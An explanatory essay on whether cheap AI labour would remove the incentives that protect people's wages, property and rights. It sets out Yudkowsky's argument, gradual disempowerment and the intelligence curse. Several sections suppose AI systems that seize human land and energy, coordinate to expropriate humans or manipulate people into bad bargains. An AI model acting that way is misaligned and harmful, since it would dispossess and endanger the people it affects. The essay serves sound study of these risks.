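# Cheap, Scalable AI Labour and the Incentive to Break the Rules That Protect People

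## Wages, ownership and the rules that protect people

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to ordinary people if machines could do all paid work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Some expect that AI systems, companies or governments would lose a main reason to respect people's property, rights and lives. Others, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, expect that laws would stay in force and people would live better than they do now, supported by property, public benefits and trade. Both groups accept that human labour may lose most of its market price.

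AI labour is work AI systems do, in software or through robots, that people would otherwise do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, and Barnett's fits this debate best. It defines AGI as a technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical ones.

### How a market sets a wage

In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour. Suppose a bakery with two ovens makes 100 loaves a day with one worker, 180 with two, 240 with three and 280 with four. The fourth worker adds 40 loaves, and if each loaf leaves $2 after flour and fuel, he adds $80 a day. The owner would lose money by paying him more than that, and if she paid him less, a rival could profitably hire him away. The four workers are interchangeable, so none of them can get more than $80, because she would lose only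 that much by letting any one of them go.

For a whole economy, economists write the same thing as a derivative. Let Y be output, L labour, and K capital, the produced goods used in production, such as ovens, factories, data centres and software. The wage is then w = ∂Y/∂L, the rate at which output rises with labour while capital stays fixed. More capital or better technology usually raises the wage, because each worker has more to work with. Adding workers without adding capital lowers it. A fifth baker sharing the two ovens might add only 20 loaves, and then all five earn $40 each.

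Unions, minimum-wage laws and employers without local rivals push actual pay away from this figure, which does not account for what a worker needs. The subsistence wage, which is just enough to keep a worker alive, is determined separately. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) describes how it acts as a floor when all workers are human: if pay drops below subsistence, people starve, labour grows scarcer, and pay rises again. This grim protection lasts only as long as employers cannot find workers who live on less.

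### Workers that their owners can copy

Raising a human baker takes nearly two decades, but because an AI worker is a program, its owner can start another copy wherever a computer or robot is free to run it. Barnett contrasts the world's computing power, which routinely doubles every few years, with the American railway network, which would take enormous planning and slow permitting to double. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation, refers to trillions of digital workers and robots.

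Suppose that a robot as good as the bakery's human bakers costs $30 a day, including hardware and electricity. The owner can now replace any of her staff for $30, so no human baker can ask for more, however much bread she sells. If food and rent cost a person $50 a day, a baker can no longer live on his wages. The old floor under wages doesn't help him, because robots can replace bakers who leave the trade, so labour doesn't become scarce. As Barnett points out, the floor would become the energy cost of running an AI worker.

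The result is less certain than the sum suggests. If robots and chips run short, buyers bid up the price of renting them, and the human wage rises too. Cheap labour may also make food cheaper and speed up the building of ovens and the invention of better ones. Barnett's own wage model allows for many years of good wages before any fall.

Copying also changes which workers an employer can get. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) observes that employers now offer huge sums for a single star researcher after a breakthrough, and often still fail to hire the right person. With AI, anyone who can pay for the chips could run a copy of a star. The essay concludes that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. Employers could buy equipment instead of having to find, persuade and keep people.

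In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that includes a revised version of that essay, Drago and Laine (2025) illustrate the choice with an office in 2030, where an AI system does a junior employee's job slightly better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The price is their assumption. They then reason, with ordinary business sense, that a manager who is fond of her junior staff still has competitors who will buy the system.

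### Work, property and transfers

Low wages do not by themselves mean low living standards, because people also get income from transfers and from assets such as shares, bonds, houses and land. Transfers are payments, such as pensions and medical benefits, that the recipient does no work for at the time.

*Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) shows the rough proportions. The amounts below are annual rates, and the shares are calculated from them.

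| Source of personal income, United States, December 2025 | $ billion | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' pay and benefits | 15,967 | 60.2% |
| Income of self-employed owners | 2,122 | 8.0% |
| Interest, dividends and rent | 5,361 | 20.2% |
| Transfers | 5,109 | 19.3% |
| Less: contributions to social insurance | −2,045 | −7.7% |
| Total | 26,512 | 100% |

Self-employed owners earn income from both work and property. Part of a dentist's profit, for example, is pay for dentistry, and part is a return on the practice. Whether this mixed income is counted as coming from work or from property, work supplies well over half of the total. The averages also overstate how much most households get from ownership. Barnett and his co-authors note that most families have some assets, typically a retirement portfolio or a home, but that these supply only a small portion of what they live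 on now.

More than three quarters of transfers are Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the main American programmes for pensions and medical care. Unemployment insurance is $37.5 billion, less than 1% of the total. So the United States already moves a great deal of money to people who do not work, but very little of it goes to people because they have lost a job.

The sources of income also differ in how much they depend on other people keeping the rules, which matters more for this dispute than their size. An employer pays wages because he wants tomorrow's work, and a worker who isn't paid can stay at home. A pensioner has no work to withhold and depends on the government continuing to honour her claim. A shareholder can sell his shares, but only to someone who also expects the company and the courts to honour them. If wages dwindled, people would have to rely on the kinds of income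 that depend most on others keeping the rules. Governments would also need another tax base, because part of the money for today's transfers comes from taxes on wages.

### What "economically worthless" means

A person is economically worthless, in the sense used here, if his labour adds less to others' output than his upkeep costs. The term refers to the price of his labour, not his moral worth. It fits both the baker who can earn $30 and needs $50 and a retired teacher who does no paid work. Both may live well if savings, a pension or relatives cover the gap.

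Whether a person is a net cost to an indifferent agent is a separate question. An indifferent agent neither likes nor dislikes a person and cares only about what he contributes to its goals. Everybody uses land and energy. If the agent has another use for that land and energy, and values that use more than anything the person can offer in trade, it would do better if he were gone, leaving aside what it would take to remove him.

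Either condition can hold without the other. Take a carpenter who earns $100 a day, spends $40 on his keep, and owns the plot under his workshop. He is not economically worthless, but a data-centre operator with no regard for him might make $500 a day from that plot, far more than it could gain by buying his furniture. The retired teacher may live in a valley whose land nobody else wants, and a robot-maker on another continent loses nothing by her living there.

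Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives examples of both kinds. Horses are an example of labour worth less than its upkeep, because once there were cars, it was not always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on. The European conquest of the Americas is an example of net cost, because the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land. Yudkowsky grants that the amounts at stake would be tiny for a far more capable AI. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity would need 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But he argues that an agent with no wish to keep people alive has no reason to give up even that much energy.

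Economists often invoke comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at producing everything can still gain by specialising in what he gives up least to produce. The principle is sound, and it shows that trade is better than no trade. But it does not show that the earnings will buy enough food, as Barnett himself stresses, and it leaves out the possibility of taking what others own instead of trading with them. Whether a thief would gain from that depends on how much he would lose from the fighting and the lost trade.

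### Why most people are safe now

The retired teacher, with her house and her bank account, would be easy to rob. On most days nobody tries. Several reasons are at work, and they are hard to pull apart:

- People are useful to one another. Employers want workers next year, shops want customers, and governments want taxpayers and soldiers.
- People can resist. They can fight, strike or emigrate, and in a democracy they can vote a government out.
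- Others care about them, including strangers with moral convictions as well as friends and family.
- Police and courts punish theft and murder, which deters even someone who cares about nobody.

Nearly everyone accepts that all of these supports matter, but there is disagreement about how much people's protection depends on their usefulness. Some of the other supports may themselves depend on usefulness. A strike, for example, hurts an employer because the employer needs the strikers. L Rudolf L argues that since the industrial revolution a strong state has needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to thrive, so what made a state powerful also tended to be good for its people. The essay on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse* similarly argues that capitalism and democracy give institutions a reason to want people well-off and capable. On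 this view, the vote and the welfare state exist partly because of the need for workers, and they could decay once that need has gone.

Trammell and Ho take this worry seriously in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), but think it may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, who can earn little from their labour. Rich citizens fund a legal system that forces each of them to contribute, and Trammell and Ho see no reason why such an arrangement must end once work has lost its value. L Rudolf L also names moral change since the Enlightenment and affluence among the reasons states came to treat people better, and AI would presumably add to the affluence.

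The retired teacher's safety fits either account. A society may be able to protect people it does not need. Or she may be safe because she lives among millions of people it does need, including her children and former pupils, who expect to grow old themselves. Today's welfare states cannot show which account is right, because most people in them still work or depend on somebody who does.

### Who would break the rules

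The social rules that protect people are the laws and norms that secure property, contracts and claims such as pensions, and that ban violence. Breaking them includes expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent, by force or by changing the law. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between three possible culprits.

Yudkowsky's argument is about AI systems with goals of their own. Such a system might have no sympathy for people at all, and it would be tempted by the land and energy they use. The question of net cost therefore matters most here, and human wages hardly matter.

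People who own AI pose a different problem, because their systems may obey them perfectly. Trammell and Ho mention a world of self-replicating autonomous drones in which the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political or economic influence. But owners are human beings with relatives and consciences, and they live under the state's laws as long as states remain stronger than they are.

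States make that law, so a government that wants to stop paying pensions can legally change it. L Rudolf L argues that when labour loses its value, a government loses its practical reason to listen to its citizens, because machines would keep both the economy and the army going. The government would also need fewer people to go along with an order to use force.

Reducing one of these dangers can leave the others untouched or make them worse. If engineers learned to make AI systems reliably do what their owners want, they would remove much of the danger from runaway AI, but they would also give owners and states a more dependable tool. A constitution may restrain a government, but it does little against a machine that can ignore the courts. States can also protect people, since a government that stays answerable to its voters is the obvious defence against predatory owners.

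### The positions and what divides them

Yudkowsky holds that superintelligent systems that do not care about people would take what people need to live. Drago and Laine hold that states and companies would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, though they think deliberate choices about technology and institutions can prevent this. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), doubts that owning property will protect anyone, because industrialists who started with far less quickly overtook the old landowners. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, revisiting Thomas Piketty's work on inequality, expect full automation to bring ever-growing inequality, with the heirs of the most patient and sophisticated investors far ahead. Trammell and Ho think lasting support for people who do not work is possible, and that direct control over capital might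 secure it better than a monthly payment. Barnett expects wages to collapse eventually and most people to prosper anyway, though he does not rule out their losing that wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

These positions depend on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does cheap AI labour push human wages below the cost of living? When is taking more profitable than trading? How have rulers and owners treated people whose labour they did not need? Do today's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, follow the rules when there is something to gain by breaking them? Can shares, votes and courts protect people who have stopped working?

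## The case that AI agents would stop respecting human property

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his September 2024 essay on the Sun and its light to refute the idea that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, would leave humanity alone. Proponents of this idea argue that the Solar System has so much energy and matter that superintelligences could build whatever they liked elsewhere without troubling the Earth. Yudkowsky describes this view as common among effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible.

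He starts with a sum. A superintelligence that wanted energy might enclose the Sun in solar collectors, a structure that physicists call a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth has a radius r of 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, so the gap would take up

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sphere, less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, and gets $77.18. Arnault would never miss the money, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks.

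People might offer to trade their labour for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence wouldn't need to trade sunlight for human labour, because it could get the same work more cheaply from another AI.

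Rich people do give money away, and Arnault gave to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. But his fortune would cover only about two billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so anyone who hopes to live on his generosity has to be one of the causes he likes. Yudkowsky stresses that the analogy shows only that the size of the Solar System is no reason for comfort. It leaves open whether an AI would care about people.

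### What comparative advantage leaves out

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4. Sylvania is worse at making both, and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country still has 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

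So Freedonia gains one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two hours by farming Sylvania's fields itself, it would gain more by taking the land. The theory doesn't cover that choice, because it takes both countries' existence for granted. Freedonia could even drive the Sylvanians out, settle better hot-dog makers on their land and trade with them instead.

The calculations about sunlight matter only if some superintelligence would want all of it, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Curing cancer takes a system that doesn't give up easily. A lazy AI might find that the easiest course was to build an energetic one to serve it. One ambitious system among many could be enough, just as somebody will always try to pick up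 a free billion dollars even if most people would not.

Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn without anything like human passion, but the comparison doesn't fully support his argument. Stockfish defends the pawns on the board but doesn't try to get a faster computer, though that would also help it win. A company could likewise profit from a system that worked tirelessly on its assigned tasks without trying to take the Sun's energy for itself. Yudkowsky has a deeper argument, that training may leave an AI with a jumble of goals, at least one of them so broad that a little more energy always helps achieve it. He only outlines this argument in the essay, and a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced.

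### When workers are plentiful and land is not

In the comments below the essay, Barnett objected that ordinary workers get far more than $77 from billionaires, and that some countries with almost no army are safe beside much stronger neighbours. He thinks even selfish agents prefer trade to war, because war usually costs more.

One reader answered that today's relative peace depends on unusual conditions. Skilled labour is expensive and resources are comparatively cheap, and AGI would reverse this. An army that seized Zurich today would get the offices, but the bankers and engineers who make the city rich could flee or refuse to work, and their replacements would take decades to raise and train. An army with AI workers it could copy would be able to fill the offices within days.

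Another reader made the point in terms of what limits production. Today's economy is labour-constrained, because a firm with money can often buy another machine more easily than it can find another good engineer. Once firms could copy engineers, hardware would be the limit and the economy would become capital-constrained.

A toy formula shows how cheap AI labour could change what is worth taking. Let output be Y = √(T × L), where T is acres of land and L is the number of workers, human or AI. With 100 acres and 100 workers, output is 100, and an extra acre or an extra worker adds about 0.5. If AI copies bring the number of workers to 10,000, output rises to 1,000, but another worker adds only about 0.05 while another acre adds about 5, as much as a hundred extra workers. Other formulas give different numbers, but in most standard models land becomes more valuable relative to labour when the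 number of workers grows and the amount of land does not. A family living on ten acres then has less to offer its neighbours, and there is more to gain from taking its land.

"Capital-constrained" may be slightly misleading, though, because robots and data centres are capital, and AI workers could build more of them. Land, minerals and sunlight are harder to increase. An AI that can build its own factory may have little reason to steal someone's shares in another factory, and more reason to take their land.

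Barnett replied that nobody had offered a precise theory of why the world is peaceful now. Easy long-distance trade and communication may be a large part of the explanation, and he expects both to continue. He argued that expensive capital might even discourage war because a counter-attack on factories would hurt more, an argument that holds only if the victim can counter-attack.

Barnett also suggested that labour could stay scarce if laws limited the creation of AIs, if it proved hard to give them the right goals, or if AIs agreed to limit their own numbers. His critic doubted that the law would stop a company from making more copies of an AI that regulators had already approved. The critic added that AIs able to make such an agreement could coordinate rather well, an ability Barnett elsewhere doubts they would have. So cheap copying may well change what is scarce, but it is much less clear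 that scarce labour keeps the peace today.

### The argument premise by premise

Critics of relying on property rights have also put together a more general argument, which doesn't depend on Dyson spheres or on any view about war. Laid out in steps, it has four premises:

1. Capitalism has been good for people because capitalists could not replace them with something faster, better and cheaper.
2. AI systems would value people's land and capital but not their work.
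3. People could not stop AI systems from taking what they own, and nobody else would make the AI systems pay for it.
4. The AI systems do not value people's lives or welfare for their own sake. AI researchers would say that they lack value alignment.

If all these premises are true, nothing keeps people inside the property system. The premises about replacement and land are economic, the premise that people could not resist is about power, and the last concerns what AI systems care about.

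A reader's comment on the essay *The Dial of Progress* states the opening premise very broadly, calling the scarcity of human intelligence and labour the foundation of cooperation, compassion and care in every society since the hunter-gatherers. That is hard to believe, since parents look after babies who produce nothing. The narrower claim about capitalism is more plausible, but Barnett disputes it. He thinks property is secure mainly because owners fear the precedent that confiscation would set. If the public could confiscate Jeff Bezos's fortune, other people would wonder what stopped it from confiscating theirs.

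The premise about power marks the biggest difference between AI systems and selfish humans. A person who cares about nobody else still obeys most laws, because breaking them could send him to prison and leave nobody willing to sign a contract with him. The argument assumes an agent powerful enough that it no longer has to worry about humans doing either. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends that assumption by arguing that superhuman minds would think so fast that people would seem little more than statues to them, with nothing to offer that would make people worth including in a treaty.

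Such agents might also benefit less from law in general. The abstract for a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), lists human limitations that rules help people work around. People can handle only so much information, they play favourites, and they struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems do not have the same limitations, so they would have less reason to value the rule of law. They would still have some reason, because two AIs that wanted the same mine would need a way to settle who got it.

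### The comparison with animals

Supporters of the argument point out that humans have long held this kind of power over animals. People clear forests when they want the land, since most of the animals there do no work that people would pay for, the animals can't resist, and no other power protects them. People value chickens for their meat and eggs, but this has done little for the chickens' welfare. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same comparison, noting that humans did not respect the property rights of the dodo. Some laws protect pets and ecosystems, but they reflect what humans happen to like.

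One reply is that animals lost their land because no legal system counted them as owners, not because they were weak. Many people are too weak to stop a burglar, but the police still protect them. Humans would already have title deeds, bank accounts and courts when AI agents arrived.

Humans had a selfish reason to protect one another's property, because each person gains from a police force that stops others from robbing him. Nobody made animals owners because no selfish person gains by giving deer the title to a forest. Once AI systems no longer needed human work and had nothing to fear from human anger, they would have as little reason to uphold human property rights as humans have to grant property rights to deer.

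Already owning property might not protect people much either. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it, and the humans are supposed to obey. The book makes no claim about when the arrangement would break down or what would replace it, but it predicts that the humans would end up with almost all the real power.

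The comparison with mice makes it too easy to argue that AI agents would stop respecting human property, because humans, unlike mice, can read a deed, complain about a broken contract or hire a lawyer. A closer match may be a baby who inherits a house, since the courts will keep it for her even though she can't defend it and doesn't know she owns it. But judges were once babies, and many have children, so the example doesn't settle what a judge who had never been a child, such as an AI, would do. The treatment of animals is good evidence that the strong can leave the weak out of their property system indefinitely, but weaker evidence that they would throw out owners who were already in it and could argue back.

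### What follows if a premise is false

The argument is weakened surprisingly little by dropping the premise about capitalism's past. Even if people owe their safety to something other than their usefulness as workers, AI systems could still not care about people, want their land and be able to take it. The premise is there mainly to answer the objection that markets have served people well so far and will go on doing so.

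If AI systems wanted human work, they would lose something by killing or robbing the people who do it. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes to build on this by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. The paper argues that humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and that the value of future trades would make peace the better strategy for both. It says that this would not prevent every conflict. Guive Assadi, in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), describes Salib and Goldstein as imagining AIs that still want to employ humans, for instance to maintain data centres. Their plan would be much less useful once robots could do that work.

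Some demand for human work might survive even then. Amish craftspeople live partly by selling novelties to customers who don't have to care about the Amish, and a tiny share of a vast economy could support many people. But this demand depends on AI systems, or the people who own them, wanting things made by humans. If they wanted only a few performers or craftsmen, their demand would not protect everyone else.

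The other half of the case is the claim that AI systems would want what people own. If they could get all the land and energy they needed from the oceans or from space more easily than by taking it from people, they would have no reason to steal. People would then be safe even from systems that didn't care about them, but only while those alternatives remained easier. Yudkowsky's example of the gap in the sphere addresses this case, since a system that had already used the rest of the sunlight might still want the last half-billionth.

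The argument depends more on the claim that nobody could make AI systems pay. If that claim is false, an indifferent AI would have to bargain, as indifferent people do now. The pressure to pay could come from other AIs rather than from humans. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expropriating humans who live only off their property would still weaken property rights, and so threaten the AIs' own holdings. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn, so one AI could rob humans without alarming the others. The farmer example doesn't show whether AIs could coordinate on treating humans like hens.

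Finally, AI systems might care about people a little. Even a very faint liking for people would be enough for an AI to give up half a billionth of its income to keep them alive. But it could treat them like pets, feeding them well without letting them own anything, so that all they had depended on its goodwill. For people to keep their property, AI systems would also have to care about people's freedom to run their own lives.

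Even if AI agents respected human property, that might not be enough to protect people. A system much cleverer than its customers could end up with their land without breaking a property rule, by talking them into a series of bad bargains or selling them something addictive.

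## The case that states and owners would stop needing people

Yudkowsky worries that AI systems with their own goals could take people's property. Other writers think people could lose their protection even if every AI system obeyed its owner. They argue that managers, investors and officials would gradually stop spending money on people who no longer added to profits or tax revenue, and that people could no longer make them continue.

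L Rudolf L made this case in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* and later, as Rudolf Laine, extended it with Luke Drago in *The Intelligence Curse*. The first essay begins with the claim that money can't reliably buy outstanding talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead, which L Rudolf L attributes to its people. Outstanding people are rare, investors who don't know a field have trouble recognising them, and many care too much about their own projects to work on somebody else's.

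A buyer of AI labour could copy an AI that is an excellent engineer and give the copies any job, however dull. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people with talent but no money would lose their usual way of gaining influence. For example, a venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find human founders.

Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. L Rudolf L thinks that people without useful work would have to rely instead on the benevolence of governments and AI owners. Poverty isn't his main fear. He estimates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000, but somebody would have to choose to give it.

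### When people can't withhold their work

Suppose a port pays its dockers $300,000 a day and loses $2 million for each day they strike, so the owners have good reason to settle. Once the owners can rent robots that do the same work for $200,000 a day, a strike saves them $100,000 a day, and the dockers can no longer win anything by walking out. Workers elsewhere couldn't help by striking too if robots could also do their jobs.

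Governments face the same pressure today. A strike in an important industry or unrest in the army forces them to listen, because they need workers and soldiers. Citizens can also argue that money spent on them will make the country stronger in ten years. If a government spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling and this raises her pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years, a 30% tax on the extra pay brings in $240,000, ignoring interest. If AI does the job she would have had, her schooling brings in no extra tax. Her parents may still vote for good schools, but the government loses a financial reason to fund them.

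### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine named their series after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. A rentier state lives on income from such resources and depends little on taxing its people's work, so it gains little by making them more productive. Oil states vary, from Norway to Equatorial Guinea, but Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of the same incentive. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state that lived on AI would lack both of these reasons to invest in its people.

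Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on a few AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their most junior workers first. A firm that has bought AI agents for simple office work stops hiring graduates. During the next recession it lays off junior staff, and as the agents improve it lays off their managers too. A few boards might eventually replace the chief executive. Each step saves money, and nobody has to decide that the company should get rid of people altogether. Drago and Laine admit that regulation, unions and the importance of personal relationships could slow this down.

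One objection is that customers will always want people for some jobs. Most parents would rather leave their children with a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that someone also has to pay for the school. Parents without wages can't, and a government that expects no return may not want to. Companies could do without customers who have no wages by selling land, energy, chips and robots to one another, to governments and to the very rich. This is a good reply to the claim that human preferences alone will save jobs, but it is weaker where parents have dividends or pensions to spend or can still vote on the school budget.

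### What keeps institutions responsive

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that large institutions serve people partly because they can't work without them. People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A customer can buy coffee thanks to farmers, drivers and baristas who mostly work for the money, and he has money because somebody pays for his work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60% of the income.

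If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to cater to them. The change could start before AI is able to do the work, because students won't train for jobs they expect to disappear, and firms won't train them either. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in what it produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford food and housing. That could happen without anyone stealing from them or breaking a contract, so secure property rights would not be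 enough to protect people who owned little.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to do the everyday work of the state. Officials and judges interpret laws, and they can use discretion when a rule would have cruel results. If AI systems drafted and applied the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to object. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice about which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant.

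The paper makes a similar argument about culture. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, chose and passed on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but it is weak evidence that culture could do without people.

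### Soldiers and police

A ruler who wants to rob or kill his subjects needs others to do it for him. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains governments. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that mistreats the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as a whole unit.

This restraint often fails. Soldiers and police have carried out many massacres, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which needed human support still committed genocide. But even totalitarian rulers have had to recruit enforcers and keep them loyal. With autonomous weapons, a small group could do without most of them. AI surveillance could also help the group find the organisers of a revolt before it began, so people could lose the ability to rebel at about the same time as they lost the protection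 of soldiers who might refuse orders.

Drago and Laine compare the spread of bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. Cheap drones could in principle help rebels as iron did, but Drago and Laine expect them to favour the state. They note that some autocrats, including the rulers of Oman, built welfare states when they feared revolt. A ruler with an automated army would have less to fear and could later take the benefits back.

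L Rudolf L is less sure about the danger of a coup. Fewer people would have to cooperate, but whoever programmed the weapons could also restrict their use more tightly. A parliament might require armed robots to reject unlawful orders or wait for approval from several officials. The protection would then depend on whoever could change the software, and a plotter would need to win over far fewer people than he would now need to persuade to fire on a crowd.

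### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can spread harmful influence through the same connections that let them correct one another. Governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments, so people might hope that if one institution stopped serving them, another would step in. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that made large profits by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising against rules that would slow the replacement, and then use the extra profits to pay for more.

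Attempts to repair the damage could also create new dependence. If wages disappeared and the government paid everyone a monthly income from taxes on AI, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A citizen who wanted to protest would have to consider whether she could lose her income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, whose reasons for listening to people would also be weakening.

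Some such measures could work even if the argument is right. A democracy could protect the payments in its constitution, or have an independent fund make them. The argument is that a government kept honest partly by its need for taxpayers would have to stay honest without that need, just as it became more responsible for their survival.

### Could owners change course?

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic asked how people could lose control of AI systems that obeyed them. Shareholders would still own the companies and know roughly what their AI workers were doing, and could reassign them if the results were bad. The critic assumed that AI systems would rarely deceive their owners, that no powerful society would give AIs strong property rights before it trusted their values, and that there would be no world war. Under those conditions, the critic thought a few people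 might well gain far too much power, but didn't see how everybody could lose it.

One of the paper's authors replied that knowing about a problem is often not enough. A chief executive can stop harmful conduct in his own company, but if the conduct is profitable, his competitors may continue it and take his customers. Another participant pointed to AI developers who warn that their technology is dangerous and then say they can't stop because others would carry on.

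Governments can often solve this problem between companies. A ban on child labour applies to every factory, so a decent owner doesn't lose business by obeying it. But no government can impose such a rule on rival countries. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind one that didn't.

The disadvantage of spending on people might build up slowly. Suppose one country reinvests everything it produces and grows by 30% a year, while another starts at the same size but spends 2% of its output on its people and grows by 29.4%. After 50 years, the first economy would be about 26% larger. If people's needs grew more slowly than the economy, the share spent on them would fall and the gap would be smaller. Such a gap might matter in a war between equals, but it would give a rich country plenty of time to look after its citizens. Competition is a more serious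 threat if people take up a large share of the resources, or if even a small military lead is decisive.

The critic also asked for a concrete story, believable at each step, in which people end up with no power at all. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains roughly such a story. In 2030, robots with trade unions join the workforce as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all valuable work, and humans become a minority of consumers and voters. But the story doesn't meet the critic's challenge, because it starts by giving robots legal standing, which the critic assumed they wouldn't get.

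*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. It agrees that people will stop earning wages, but they could in principle live on shares or on taxes paid by AI companies. It is more interested in a version where AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power.

These objections weaken the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control more than the claim that most people would. If a few thousand shareholders could still direct the machines, humans would be in charge, but a family without shares would depend on the shareholders or the government to treat it well. This is close to what L Rudolf L originally feared.

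### Could everybody else resist?

Voters are the obvious check on those shareholders. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, holds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expected politicians to win elections by promising food to hungry voters. L Rudolf L calls democracy the best thing in people's favour, but points out that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Another 27% lives in closed autocracies, where people can't vote their rulers out.

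It also matters whether voters could undo a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, an economy run mostly by AI would permanently disempower people only if a large majority wanted to change course and couldn't. Kulveit and colleagues explain how pressure could build in that direction more clearly than they explain why it would go that far.

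Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as passive, because they describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the opposition those changes would provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. The people now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over its economy differ so much from American conditions.

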